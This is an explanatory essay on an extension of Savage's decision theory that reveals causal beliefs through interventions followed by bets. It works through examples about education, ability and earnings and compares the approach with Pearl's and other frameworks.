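# Choosing interventions before bets: an extension of Savage's framework to causal beliefs

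## Savage's theory of choice, and what it cannot say about causes

Decision theory studies how people choose, or ought to choose, when they are uncertain about the outcome. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved one of its central results. If a person's choices among bets meet a short list of conditions, that person behaves as though they held definite probabilities and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value the possible outcomes. The result matters because it links beliefs, which are unobservable, to choices that an observer can in principle record.

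Choices among Savage's bets cannot reveal beliefs about causes. A person who thinks that education and income go together would make the same choices whether or not they also think that education raises income. In *Causality*, the economist Pablo Schenone (2017) proposed an extension in which the decision maker first sets some variables to chosen values (a policy intervention) and then bets on the rest. These choices can reveal a causal model, and under one further condition that model agrees with the "do-probabilities" that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses to calculate the effects of interventions. The difference between observing a value and setting it also matters in a long philosophical dispute about rational choice, whose best-known case is Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already acted on a forecast of what the agent will do.

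### States, consequences and bets

In Savage's theory, a state is a description of the world that resolves all the decision maker's uncertainty relevant to the decision. A consequence is what the decision maker ends up with. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. When the consequences are sums of money, an act is a bet, such as "$1 if it rains, nothing otherwise". The word "bet" is more convenient because it leaves "action" free for what an agent does in the world.

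The theory starts from one person's ranking of all such bets, including many that nobody would ever offer. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, compactly restate the six axioms that Savage imposed on this ranking. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and the person must prefer some consequences to others. Preferences between bets with only two possible payoffs indicate the person's beliefs. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. This preference reflects a belief about the weather only if it doesn't depend on the prizes, so another axiom requires it to stay the same for every pair of a better and a worse prize.

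Under the sure-thing principle, if two bets pay the same whenever some event fails to happen, the choice between them must not depend on the shared payment. A related axiom requires that a better prize stay better when the decision maker collects it only if a given event occurs, unless they regard that event as impossible. As Dubois and colleagues explain, these five conditions give a consistent ranking of events from less to more likely, but not numerical probabilities. To get those, Savage added a condition on small events. If one bet is preferred to another, it must be possible to divide the states into pieces so small that changing either bet's payoff on any single piece to some given prize leaves the preference intact. A finite set of states cannot be divided this way, so Savage's own theorem needs infinitely many.

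From the six axioms Savage derived a probability μ over events and a utility function u over consequences. With finitely many states the formula would read: the decision maker prefers bet f to bet g exactly when

Σ μ(s) u(f(s)) > Σ μ(s) u(g(s)),

where the sums run over the states s. The probability is unique, and the utility is unique apart from the choice of its zero and its unit. This uniqueness rests on the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state. If a dollar were worth twice as much to someone in the rain, their choices would look like those of a person who thought rain more likely.

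Schenone keeps the number of states finite, reasoning that causality has nothing to do with how many there are, and so must derive expected utility without Savage's condition on small events. The February 2019 version borrowed axioms from the economist Faruk Gul, one of which requires that the states divide into two equally likely events. This is restrictive because a single yes-or-no variable with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 violates it, and such variables arise once interventions have fixed everything else. The April 2020 version assumes only that preferences have the expected utility form with a unique probability, and lets readers choose any set of axioms that guarantees this.

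### How a bet reveals a conditional belief

Schenone's running illustration is a statistician, Alex, who thinks about the ability, education and lifetime earnings of a certain Mr. Kane. Let A be 1 if Kane has high ability, E be 1 if Kane has a college degree, and L be 1 if Kane earns more than $100,000 a year, with each variable 0 otherwise. There are then eight states. Suppose Alex gives high ability a probability of 0.5, and gives a degree a probability of 0.8 if ability is high and 0.2 if it is low. The remaining beliefs concern earnings:

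| A | E | P(A, E) | P(L=1 given A, E) | P(A, E and L=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

States with a degree have a total probability of 0.5, and states with both a degree and high earnings have a total probability of 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41. So P(L=1 given E=1) = 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. The same calculation for states without a degree gives P(L=1 given E=0) = 0.19/0.5 = 0.38.

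An observer could discover these figures from Alex's choices. In Schenone's version, Alex can take a bet that pays $1 if Kane has a degree and high earnings, costs $1 if Kane has a degree and low earnings, and pays nothing if Kane has no degree. If Alex values money in proportion to its amount, the bet is worth 0.41 − 0.09 = 0.32 dollars, so Alex takes it over a sure payment of zero. The matching bet, which applies only if Kane has no degree, is worth 0.19 − 0.31 = −0.12 dollars, so Alex turns it down. These choices show that Alex believes education and earnings are positively correlated.

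An observer can find the exact number by offering Alex a choice between two bets. The first pays $1 if Kane has a degree and high earnings. The second pays c dollars if Kane has a degree, whatever the earnings. Alex prefers the first bet as long as 0.41 is more than 0.5c, which means c is below 0.82. The value of c at which Alex switches is Alex's conditional belief that Kane has high earnings given a degree. Because both bets pay nothing if Kane has no degree, the sure-thing principle implies that Alex's choice reflects only what Alex thinks about the states in which Kane has one.

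### Two people with the same bets and different causes

A politician asks Alex whether a law that forced everyone to get a degree would raise earnings. The gap between 0.82 and 0.38 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because part of it comes from ability. Learning that Kane chose to take a degree raises Alex's probability of high ability from 0.5 to 0.8. That probability should stay at 0.5 if Alex learns instead that somebody forced the degree on Kane, regardless of Kane's wishes or talents. Schenone points out that a preference between bets on earnings after Kane has freely earned a degree doesn't imply the same preference after someone has imposed the degree, or vice versa.

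Comparing people of equal ability does not settle the politician's question. In the table, a degree goes with a 0.2 higher chance of high earnings at both levels of ability, and an observer can elicit that from bets too, but it does not show whether the degree raises earnings. Suppose Alex holds that ability influences education and that both influence earnings. A colleague, Robin, believes instead that ability and family connections settle early on whether Kane will earn well, and that people who expect to earn well are more inclined to spend years at college. For Robin, P(L=1) is 0.86 when ability is high and 0.34 when it is low. Robin's probability of a degree depends on ability and earnings together, at about 0.84 for (A,L) = (1,1), 0.57 for (1,0), 0.29 for (0,1) and 0.15 for (0,0).

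Multiplying these out gives all eight states the same probabilities that Alex gives them. For example, high ability, a degree and high earnings have probability 0.5 × 0.86 × (0.36/0.43) = 0.36, as in the table. If Alex and Robin also value money alike, they rank all of Savage's bets in the same order, because μ and u determine the ranking. So no bet on ability, education and earnings can reveal that they disagree about the effect of forcing Kane to get a degree. Alex expects it to raise Kane's earnings, and Robin expects it to have no effect on them.

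Savage's states are meant not to depend on what the decision maker chooses, so the law itself cannot simply be added to the options his theory ranks. A bet on Kane's earnings meets this requirement, since betting does not change what Kane earns. But a law that puts Kane through college changes whether Kane has a degree, so E cannot be part of the state once the law is among the options. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013) distinguishes the alternative a person chooses, which the person controls directly, from what the person controls only through that choice. In its example, a smoker decides whether to quit and may or may not get cancer. There are four states of the world, one for each way cancer could depend on the decision: cancer in either case, in neither, only if the smoker continues, or only if the smoker quits.

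The same move would work for Kane. Probabilities for the four possibilities (high earnings only with a degree, only without one, either way, or neither way) would contain the missing causal judgement. But bets on these possibilities are an awkward basis for a theory of revealed belief. Kane either gets the degree or does not, so we see earnings in only one of the two cases, which may not be enough to settle a bet on "high earnings only with a degree". A bet on earnings after somebody has imposed the degree can be settled by observing those earnings.

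### Graphs as summaries of independence

Statisticians often draw beliefs like Alex's as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of variables joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows returns to its start. A variable's parents are the variables with an arrow directly into it. Its descendants are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward.

What such a graph summarises is conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them gives no help in predicting the other. Schenone puts this in terms of choice: someone who has to bet on the one variable would not pay even a small fee for information about the other. Any joint distribution splits into a product of conditional probabilities, one variable at a time, in whatever order one likes. In Alex's order,

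P(A, E, L) = P(A) × P(E given A) × P(L given A, E).

A graph fits a distribution if each variable's factor can be conditioned on its parents alone, which means that once the parents are known, the variable's other non-descendants don't help predict it. A graph therefore restricts the distribution only through its missing arrows. Alex's graph has every possible arrow (from A to E, from A to L and from E to L), so it rules out no distribution. Without the arrow from E to L, the last factor would be P(L given A), and education and earnings would be independent given ability.

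A graph with superfluous arrows still fits, so Schenone also requires the sets of parents to be as small as possible. For example, if three variables are all independent of one another, a graph that connects them with arrows gives a true factorisation, but only the graph with no arrows meets this requirement.

Whether one variable in a graph carries information about another depends on the shape of the path between them. If A is a common cause of E and L, they are correlated, but become independent once A is known. The same holds for a chain in which A sits between E and L. If A is instead a common effect of E and L, knowing A can create a correlation between them. The September 2019 version of Schenone's paper adds an occupation variable to the example, which education and ability both influence. Education and ability are now independent of each other. Suppose each is 0 or 1 with equal probability,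 and Kane gets a skilled job if at least one of them is 1. Education then does not predict ability in the whole population. Among people with skilled jobs, however, everyone without a degree has high ability, while only half of those with a degree do. Conditioning on occupation creates this correlation, so Schenone warns against controlling for occupation when estimating the effect of education on earnings.

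More generally, a path between two variables carries no information if it contains a known variable that is not a common effect on that path, or a common effect that is unknown and has no known descendants.

None of this makes an arrow a cause. Robin's graph has arrows from A to L, from A to E and from L to E, and it fits the table as well as Alex's does, with no arrow to spare. The ambiguity does not go away when the graph has gaps in it. In Schenone's introduction Alex holds that ability lies behind both education and earnings and that education has no effect of its own: E ← A → L. Another of the paper's characters, Charlie, believes that education produces ability and that ability alone produces earnings: E → A → L. The corresponding factorisations are

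P(A) × P(E given A) × P(L given A) and P(E) × P(A given E) × P(L given A).

They are equal, because P(A) × P(E given A) and P(E) × P(A given E) are two ways of writing P(A, E). Both graphs imply only that education and earnings are independent given ability, so any distribution that fits one fits the other. But the answer to the politician's question depends on which graph is correct, since sending Kane to college is pointless if Alex is right and may well be worthwhile if Charlie is.

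Common effects are a partial exception. Two causes of a common effect can be independent at first and become dependent once the effect is known. No chain or common cause among three variables produces this pattern, so it restricts which way the arrows can point. But reading those arrows as causes means assuming that causation and independence are related in the way the graph requires. Users of causal graphs generally take this assumption for granted, and Schenone set out to find exactly what it amounts to.

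### The history of the extension

The first version of Schenone's working paper is dated September 1, 2017, and the paper has been on the preprint server arXiv since December 2018. The decision maker stands for the researcher in the December 2018 version, but for the researcher's statistical model by the version of September 2019. The change has some bearing on how to judge the axioms, because whether an analyst would want a model to obey them now matters much more than whether people in a laboratory would.

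The April 7, 2020 version of *Causality: a decision theoretic foundation* has one background assumption, four axioms and two main theorems. The arXiv entry was last revised in July 2024, and the title now has "approach" in place of "foundation". Schenone's current abstract keeps the same plan, with one group of axioms for when a directed acyclic graph can represent the causal model and a final axiom for when Pearl's methods apply. EconPapers listed no journal version in March 2025. Schenone's faculty page at Fordham University describes the work on causality but lists three other papers as journal articles.

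## The two-stage choice: first an intervention, then a bet

Alex and Robin agree on every bet about Kane but disagree about what would happen if somebody forced Kane to get a degree. Schenone reveals this disagreement by splitting the decision into two periods. In the first, the decision maker forces some of the variables to chosen values. In the second, the decision maker bets on the remaining variables before their values are determined. The second period is an ordinary Savage problem with fewer variables in its states. The options can now include a law that puts Kane through college, because E is no longer part of the state once the law is in place.

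### Policies and the bets they leave open

The framework has finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. A state assigns a value to every variable, so Kane's three yes-or-no variables make eight states. A policy intervention, or policy for short, assigns each variable either a value or the mark ∅, which leaves the variable to nature. With the variables in the order A, E, L, the policy (∅, 1, ∅) forces Kane to have a degree and leaves ability and earnings to nature. The policy (1, 1, ∅) also forces Kane's ability to be high. Each variable has three possible entries, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. One forces nothing, six force one variable, twelve force two and eight force all three.

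A bet assigns a sum of money to each combination of values that the variables left to nature can take. There are four such combinations after (∅, 1, ∅) and two after (1, 1, ∅), where a bet consists of one payoff for high earnings and one for low earnings. If the policy forces every variable, no uncertainty remains and a bet is a fixed sum.

The decision maker ranks pairs (p, f), where p is a policy and f is a bet on the variables that p leaves to nature. If we hold the policy fixed and compare only the bets, we get the intervention preference for that policy:

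f ≻ₚ g exactly when (p, f) ≻ (p, g).

The full ranking also compares pairs with different policies, so it covers whether to force the degree at all. But Schenone's axioms concern only the choices that follow a given policy.

Intervention beliefs come from these preferences in the same way that Savage's probabilities come from his. Suppose that, after forcing the degree, Alex would rather have $1 if Kane earns well than $1 if Kane has high ability. Then Alex thinks high earnings more likely than high ability in that situation. The intervention belief μₚ is the probability distribution, over the variables left to nature, that matches all such choices:

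μₚ(B) > μₚ(C) exactly when "$1 if B" ≻ₚ "$1 if C", for all events B and C.

The policy (∅, ∅, ∅) forces nothing, so its bets are Savage's bets and its belief is Savage's μ.

A decision maker in this framework therefore has a family of beliefs, one for each policy. Savage's μ for Kane consists of seven independent numbers, since eight probabilities must sum to one. The six policies that force one variable add three numbers each, and the twelve that force two add one each, for a total of 37. Nothing yet restricts how beliefs under different policies relate to each other. In the February 2019 version, Schenone notes that any collection of probability distributions, one for each policy, is the family of intervention beliefs of some possible decision maker. Someone could believe that Kane would be rich if forced to get a degree, and also if forced not to get one, but poor if nobody intervened.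 The axioms are needed to rule out odd combinations like this.

Another way to let decisions affect the world is to include their effects in the states. Schenone compares the framework with models by the economist Edi Karni, in which a state specifies what would result from each possible action, much like the four possibilities for the smoker. For Kane, such a state would list the outcome of each of the 27 policies. There are 2²⁷ such lists, or about 134 million, even if we count only those in which forced variables take their forced values. Assigning probabilities to them would also require judgements about how Kane's earnings under one policy are related to those under another, which nobody could check. Schenone's decision maker doesn't need such judgements, because each bet follows a single policy.

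Separating the bet from the intervention is also a design choice. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) uses preferences over interventions alone, including conditional ones such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow a million dollars". Its decision maker cares directly about how the variables turn out, as a government does when it sets policy. In Schenone's framework the money comes from the bet, so an observer can vary the stakes while keeping the intervention fixed and infer a numerical probability from the decision maker's choices.

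### Observing a degree and forcing one

Alex reveals a belief about Kane's earnings given a degree through bets that are called off if nature determines that Kane has no degree. But if Alex first chooses the policy (∅, 1, ∅), which imposes the degree, nature determines only Kane's ability and earnings.

These two situations can lead to opposite choices. Let bet f pay $1 if Kane has high earnings and cost $1 otherwise, and let g pay 50 cents for sure. Suppose again that Alex values money in proportion to its amount. If Alex observes that Kane has earned a degree, the probability of high earnings is 0.82, so f is worth 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 dollars and Alex prefers it to g. (If Alex chooses between f and g as lapsing bets, before knowing about the degree, they are worth half as much, 0.32 and 0.25 dollars, and the order is the same.) Now suppose Alex's probability of high earnings after forcing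 the degree is 0.70. For now this is just a belief Alex holds, though under one further axiom it would follow from the probabilities of the eight states. Then f is worth 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 dollars, and Alex prefers g.

| | Alex observes E = 1 | Alex forces E = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of high ability | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Probability of high earnings | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Value of f | $0.64 | $0.40 |
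| Value of g | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Alex's choice | f | g |

The choice flips because f is better than 50 cents only when the probability of high earnings is above 0.75, and Alex's two beliefs fall on either side of 0.75. Schenone's illustration instead compares f with the opposite bet, which pays $1 for low earnings and costs $1 for high ones. Alex would pick f in both situations, since both probabilities are above 0.5. To find the exact intervention belief, an observer can force the degree and then raise the sure payment until Alex stops choosing f. Alex stops at 40 cents, which implies a probability of (1 + 0.40)/2 = 0.70.

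The top row of the table explains the difference, because only a degree that Kane chose to earn is evidence of high ability (0.40/0.50 = 0.80). So if Alex can choose between 60 cents for sure and a bet that pays $1 if Kane has high ability, Alex takes the bet after observing the degree and the 60 cents after forcing it.

The same method distinguishes Alex from Robin, which none of Savage's bets could do. Robin thinks that a forced degree has no effect on earnings, so Robin's probability of high earnings after the policy is the overall 0.60, and f is worth 20 cents to Robin. If the sure payment is 30 cents, Alex takes f and Robin takes the payment.

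### Expected utility, and no impossible states

Intervention beliefs exist only if choices are orderly after every policy, so the first part of Schenone's Assumption 1 requires every intervention preference to have Savage's expected utility form, with a unique probability μₚ and an increasing utility function uₚ for each policy p. For Kane this is 27 separate requirements, though the eight for policies that force every variable amount only to preferring more money to less. Two other parts of the assumption require that the list of variables leave out no confounder and that a policy not change what money is worth. Schenone doesn't count any of this as an axiom about causes. A decision maker could satisfy the first part and still hold the strange beliefs about forced degrees described above.

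Alex also has to regard every state as possible. Formally, for each state, Alex must prefer a bet that pays $1 in that state and nothing elsewhere to receiving nothing. Alex's beliefs meet this condition, since the least likely state (high ability, no degree, low earnings) has a probability of 0.03. The condition guarantees that there is always a conditional belief to compare with the intervention belief. Suppose Alex were certain that nobody of low ability ever gets a degree. The policy (0, 1, ∅) would still be available, and Alex would have some belief about earnings after it. But the probability of high earnings given low ability and a degree would be undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by zero, so Alex could not check whether forcing those values differs from observing them.

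This condition excludes strict rules from the model, such as a licence that nobody can hold without a degree. An analyst can get around that by giving the exceptions a tiny probability, but then there is almost no basis for the conditional beliefs in those cases. Schenone also states the condition only for the policy that forces nothing, so Alex could satisfy it and still be certain that a forced degree leads to high earnings. Extending positive probabilities to the other policies requires a further axiom that links beliefs after forcing to beliefs after observing.

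### A statistical model as the decision maker

A natural objection is that nobody could observe these choices. Part of the appeal of Savage's axioms is that, as Dubois and colleagues put it, they can be "operationally verified" by checking how the decision maker ranks bets. To check Schenone's axioms this way, an observer would need to see Alex's choices after Kane is forced through college, after Kane is kept out of it, and after Kane's ability is fixed.

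Schenone answers that the decision maker is an analyst's statistical model. Given a question such as whether to give a patient drug A or drug B, the model handles the uncertainty, for example by estimating the parameters of a regression, and produces a recommendation. The probability distributions that the analyst feeds into the model serve as beliefs. They are subjective because, as the September 2019 version explains, researchers have to make assumptions about the causal structure of the world, which they build into the model. The axioms are norms for such a model, so Schenone considers the difficulty of testing the setup on people irrelevant, and adds that statistical models are built to answer questions about hypothetical interventions.

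This answers the complaint for models, because an analyst can set E to 1 in a program as often as necessary and read off the distribution of earnings without sending anyone to college. But it also changes what the theorems are good for. Savage's result recovers beliefs that are otherwise hidden, whereas the analyst already has the model's probabilities and learns nothing new by recovering them from its choices among bets. The analyst can instead use the theorems to judge the model, by checking whether its probabilities after different interventions fit together as a rational person's would. This test is useful, though one could state it for the probabilities directly. Bets add an explanation of why a violation would be a mistake, for example that the model would pay for information it cannot use.

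The complaint still holds for readers who want to know what actual people believe. One of its two parts is that some policies are impossible to carry out. Nobody can give Kane high ability, so a bet that begins with that intervention can't be settled, unlike a bet on Kane's earnings, which an observer can settle by waiting. Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, call Schenone's approach "more normative" than their own and see it as showing what is possible when interventions and payoffs can vary freely. They try to infer a person's causal model from the actions the person takes, such as a doctor's choice of treatments after seeing different sets of patient data.

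The other part is the number of choices. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a survey of research on how people think about causes, conclude that neither Schenone's theory nor Halpern and Piermont's is ready for empirical use, because subjects would have to make an "impractically large number of choices". With n yes-or-no variables, the intervention beliefs contain 4ⁿ − 3ⁿ independent numbers, compared with 2ⁿ − 1 for Savage's μ. That is 37 compared with 7 for Kane's three variables, and 989,527 compared with 1,023 for ten. Someone who assumes the axioms hold needs far fewer choices, but then cannot use the answers to test the axioms.

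With very few variables, experimenters can ask people for all of their beliefs directly. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Ambuehl and Huang in which subjects spent 100 rounds interacting with a system of three yes-or-no variables. The subjects then stated their beliefs about each variable, both without intervention and after every possible intervention, and drew the causal relations as a graph. The stated beliefs predicted the subjects' choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the stated beliefs. This supports Schenone's decision to start from what people expect after an intervention and derive the graph from that. It gives weaker support for inferring those expectations from bets, because the experimenters asked for beliefs directly, and going through a complete list may suggest causal links that a subject would otherwise have ignored. Every intervention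 was also possible because the variables were artificial, which is not true of interventions on Kane's ability.

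## What it means for a decision maker to believe that one variable causes another

Schenone uses a decision maker's beliefs after each intervention to define which variables that person takes to cause which others. This definition is in the family of manipulability theories, whose core idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is that we can use a genuine cause to control its effect. For example, Alex believes that education directly causes earnings if intervening on Kane's education changes how Alex bets on Kane's earnings while further interventions keep everything else fixed.

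The definition is subjective, so Alex can believe that one variable causes another when it does not. Schenone defends it as the notion of causality economists use, in which a correlation is causal if the analyst thinks it is enough to justify recommending a policy.

### Direct causes

The definition has two steps. Take two variables i and j, and a set K of other variables. Let p be a policy that forces exactly the variables in K, and let r be a policy that forces them to the same values and also forces j. Then i is K-independent of j if, for all such policies and all bets f and g that depend on i alone,

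f ≻ᵣ g exactly when f ≻ₚ g.

The variable i is K-independent of j if, once the variables in K have been forced to their values, forcing j as well never changes a choice between bets on i. Under Schenone's second definition, j is a direct cause of i if i is not K-independent of j when K contains every variable except i and j.

To find out whether Alex thinks education is a direct cause of earnings, an observer needs Alex's choices after six policies. At each of the two ability levels, Alex forces Kane to have a degree, forces Kane not to have one, or leaves the degree to nature. The choices need to differ across these policies at only one ability level, so a degree that helped only people of high ability would still be a cause.

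The reason for fixing the other variables is clearest in a chain. Suppose a third statistician, Morgan, thinks that ability helps people get degrees and that degrees raise earnings, but that ability has no other influence on earnings: A → E → L. After forcing Kane's ability, Morgan gives a degree a probability of 0.75 if ability is high and 0.25 if it is low. Morgan's probability of high earnings is 0.7 with a degree and 0.5 without one, whatever Kane's ability. If Morgan forces only ability, the probability of high earnings is therefore

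0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.65 for high ability, and
0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.55 for low ability.

Suppose Morgan can choose between 60 cents and a bet that pays $1 if Kane earns well. If Morgan values money in proportion to its amount, Morgan takes the bet in the high-ability case and the 60 cents in the low-ability case. But ability affects earnings only through the degree. If Morgan forces the degree too, the probability of high earnings is 0.7 at both ability levels, so ability is not a direct cause of earnings.

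It also matters that the decision maker sets the other variables by intervention rather than just observing them. Education predicts ability among people we observe in skilled jobs. But if somebody gives Kane a skilled job, we can infer nothing from his having it, and setting his education then gives us no information about his ability.

Whether a cause is direct depends on the list of variables. If Morgan's list left out education, ability would be a direct cause of earnings, because forcing ability moves the probability from 0.55 to 0.65. If the list included Kane's first job, education might stop being a direct cause.

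Schenone calls j an indirect cause of i if a sequence of one or more direct causes leads from j to i, so every direct cause is also an indirect cause. Ability is an indirect cause of earnings for Morgan. An indirect cause need not make any difference to its effect. Suppose ability influences only whether graduates go on to a second degree, while earnings depend only on having a first degree. Then ability is a direct cause of education and education is a direct cause of earnings, but forcing Kane's ability would not change anyone's beliefs about his earnings.

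The third definition collects these judgements in a causal graph, with an arrow from j to i whenever j is a direct cause of i. Every decision maker in the framework has such a graph. So far, the graph could contain loops, and it might not fit the decision maker's probabilities. The axioms in the next section rule out both possibilities.

### Observing and forcing when nothing is missing

The definitions compare only choices that follow interventions. The second item of Schenone's Assumption 1 connects these choices to what the decision maker would infer from observation. Schenone describes this item as requiring a complete state space, meaning that the list of variables leaves out no confounder.

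Suppose j is a direct cause of i. Let p be a policy that forces everything except i and j, and let r be the policy that also forces j to the value y. The completeness condition requires that

μₚ(i = x given j = y) = μᵣ(i = x) for every value x of i.

If the decision maker forces every listed variable except the cause j and the effect i, then observing j and forcing j must lead to the same belief about i. In that case j can no longer be a sign of another listed variable that matters for i, so any difference would have to come from something not on the list.

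Alex would violate the condition by leaving ability off the list. The probability of high earnings is 0.70 if Kane is forced to get a degree and, we can suppose, 0.50 if Kane is forced to go without one. Education is then a direct cause of earnings. But the probability is 0.82 if Alex observes that Kane has a degree, because the degree is also a sign of ability. If Alex puts ability back on the list and forces it too, forcing a degree and observing one give the same probability.

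The same equation shows which way an arrow points. Suppose that Alex and Robin have both forced Kane's ability to be high, and that both now think he has a 0.8 chance of a degree, with a 0.9 chance of high earnings if he gets one and 0.7 if he does not. Their beliefs after observing either variable are identical, but their beliefs after forcing one are not:

| After forcing high ability | Alex | Robin |
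|---|---|---|
| Probability of high earnings, observing a degree | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of high earnings, forcing a degree | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Probability of a degree, observing high earnings | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Probability of a degree, forcing high earnings | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Alex would predict the same earnings from a given level of education whether that level was observed or forced, but would predict education differently depending on whether earnings were observed or forced. Alex's arrow therefore runs from education to earnings. Robin's predictions follow the reverse pattern, so Robin's arrow runs from earnings to education.

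The completeness condition also removes an oddity in the definition. Without it, education would be a direct cause of earnings even for a person who thinks Kane would be poor if left alone but equally rich after either intervention on his education. This person expects the same earnings whichever level of education is forced. Under the condition, the probability of high earnings when Kane chooses for himself must be a weighted average of the probabilities under the two interventions. If those two are equal, the average equals them too, so the person cannot think Kane would be poor only if left alone. Given the condition, then, education is a direct cause only if forcing different levels of it leads to different beliefs about earnings.

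The formula applies only to pairs in which one variable causes the other, so it is weaker in one respect than Schenone's explanation of it. Suppose family connections help Kane both to get into college and to find a well-paid job, the degree itself has no effect on earnings, and connections are not on the list. Education and earnings are then correlated even after Alex forces ability. But forcing either one leaves beliefs about the other unchanged, so neither causes the other and the formula does not apply. The explanation, that two variables must be independent in this situation unless one causes the other, also requires the screening-off axiom.

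### Unknown common causes

The theory assumes a complete list of variables, and no real list is complete. Schenone argues that the theory can still apply because Alex does not have to know what is missing. If Alex suspects that something else influences education, Alex can add a variable U, an "unknown but possibly existing variable", much as empirical researchers add noise terms to their models.

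This reply works better for a statistical model than for a person, who has no idea what forcing U would involve. Yet once U is on the list, the definition of a direct cause requires the decision maker to force U whenever an observer asks whether education causes earnings. U then raises the same problem as Kane's ability, which nobody can set.

The comparison with noise terms is also too reassuring. An unknown influence on education alone is harmless, because it affects earnings only through education. The problem is an unknown influence on both, which a model assumes away when it gives each variable its own independent noise term. If Alex does add a common cause U, some choice of U can explain almost any difference between observing and forcing. The completeness condition is then a rule for building models, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that a decision maker had broken it.

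### Effects that cancel

Suppose Morgan comes to think that ability also lowers earnings at any given level of education, perhaps because able people prefer interesting work to well-paid work. Morgan's probability of high earnings is now

P(L=1) = 0.5 + 0.2E − 0.1A,

and the chances of a degree are 0.75 and 0.25 as before. Forcing high ability gives 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.55. Forcing low ability gives 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55. The gain through education exactly offsets the direct loss, so Morgan bets on earnings in the same way whatever ability Kane receives.

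Ability is nevertheless a direct cause of earnings under Schenone's definition. If Morgan forces Kane to have a degree, the probability of high earnings is 0.6 with high ability and 0.7 with low ability. An observer could not discover this effect from interventions on ability alone.

Pearl (2001), in *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian*, defines a cause by its total effect. X is a "probabilistic cause" of Y if forcing X to some value, while letting everything else respond, changes the probability of some value of Y. In Morgan's original chain, ability is therefore a probabilistic cause of earnings, although it is not a direct cause under Schenone's definition. After Morgan's change of mind, the effects cancel, so ability is a direct cause of earnings but no longer a probabilistic one.

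This disagreement is mostly about the word "cause". Pearl adds that "direct cause" and "indirect cause" can be defined similarly, and the book *Metaphysics of Causation* treats total, contributing, direct and indirect causes as separate useful concepts. Which concept a politician needs depends on the policy. Given Morgan's beliefs, a programme that only raised children's ability would not change earnings, and total effects are enough to show that. A politician who also planned to make college compulsory would need to know the direct effect, because compulsory college removes the route by which ability helps. Exact cancellation also depends on the precise probabilities. If high ability gave Kane a 0.80 chance of a degree, forcing high ability would raise the probability of high earnings to 0.56, and ability would be a cause under both definitions.

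### Choices that change without a change in belief

Schenone defines causes by choices, which depend on attitudes to risk as well as on beliefs. Suppose a decision maker thinks a degree is irrelevant to earnings. With ability fixed, they put the probability of high earnings at 0.6 whether they force a degree, forbid one or leave it to nature. But forbidding the degree makes them more cautious about money, so their utility of x dollars is √x after that policy and x after the others.

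The decision maker now chooses between $50 for sure and a bet that pays $100 if Kane earns well. After forcing a degree, the decision maker compares 0.6 × 100 = 60 with 50 and takes the bet. After forbidding one, the decision maker compares 0.6 × √100 = 6 with √50 ≈ 7.07 and takes the $50. The intervention on education changes the choice of whether to bet on earnings, so education is a direct cause of earnings under the definition, even though the decision maker doesn't believe that it is.

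The fourth item of Assumption 1 is supposed to prevent this by making utility the same after every policy. In both the 2019 and the 2020 texts, the formula requires that for any two policies p and p′ and any sums x and y,

x for sure ≻ₚ y for sure exactly when x for sure ≻ₚ′ y for sure.

But the first item already makes every utility function increasing, so after any policy the decision maker prefers x to y exactly when x is the larger sum. The formula holds for the utility functions x and √x, and for any other pair of increasing ones, because choices between sure sums don't reveal attitudes to risk.

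The completeness condition excludes this example. Since education now counts as a cause of earnings, the condition requires that forbidding a degree and observing that Kane has none lead to the same choices. But if the decision maker leaves the degree to nature and both options are void unless Kane turns out to have none, the $100 bet is again the better one, so the choices differ. The example should be excluded, but not for this reason. No variable is missing from the list, so an analyst who took the violation as a sign of a hidden common cause would not find one. It would be simpler to assume outright that utility does not vary with the policy, or to define a direct cause by a change in intervention beliefs instead of a change in choices.

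### Treatments that help some patients and harm others

The hardest case for the definition is a treatment with opposite effects on different people. Suppose a doctor, Kim, thinks that half of all patients recover only if they take a certain drug and the other half recover only if they do not. Kim cannot tell the two groups apart and thinks that both are equally likely to take the drug when left alone. Kim's probability of recovery is then 0.5 whether Kim forces a patient to take the drug, withholds it or does nothing. Because Kim's bets on recovery are the same in all three cases, the drug is not a cause of recovery for Kim under the definition, even though Kim thinks it determines whether each patient recovers.

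Kim's colleague Lee thinks that half of all patients recover whether or not they are treated, and the other half never do. If the list contains only treatment and recovery, Kim and Lee make the same choices after every policy. Schenone introduced interventions because Savage's bets could not distinguish Alex from Robin, but in this case bets made after interventions cannot distinguish Kim from Lee.

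Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, propose a definition that does. They start from Savage's states, but each state specifies what would happen under every available decision, as in the four possibilities for the smoker. A variable is responsive to a decision if its value would differ between two of the options in at least one possible state. For Kim, recovery depends on treatment in every state, and for Lee in none.

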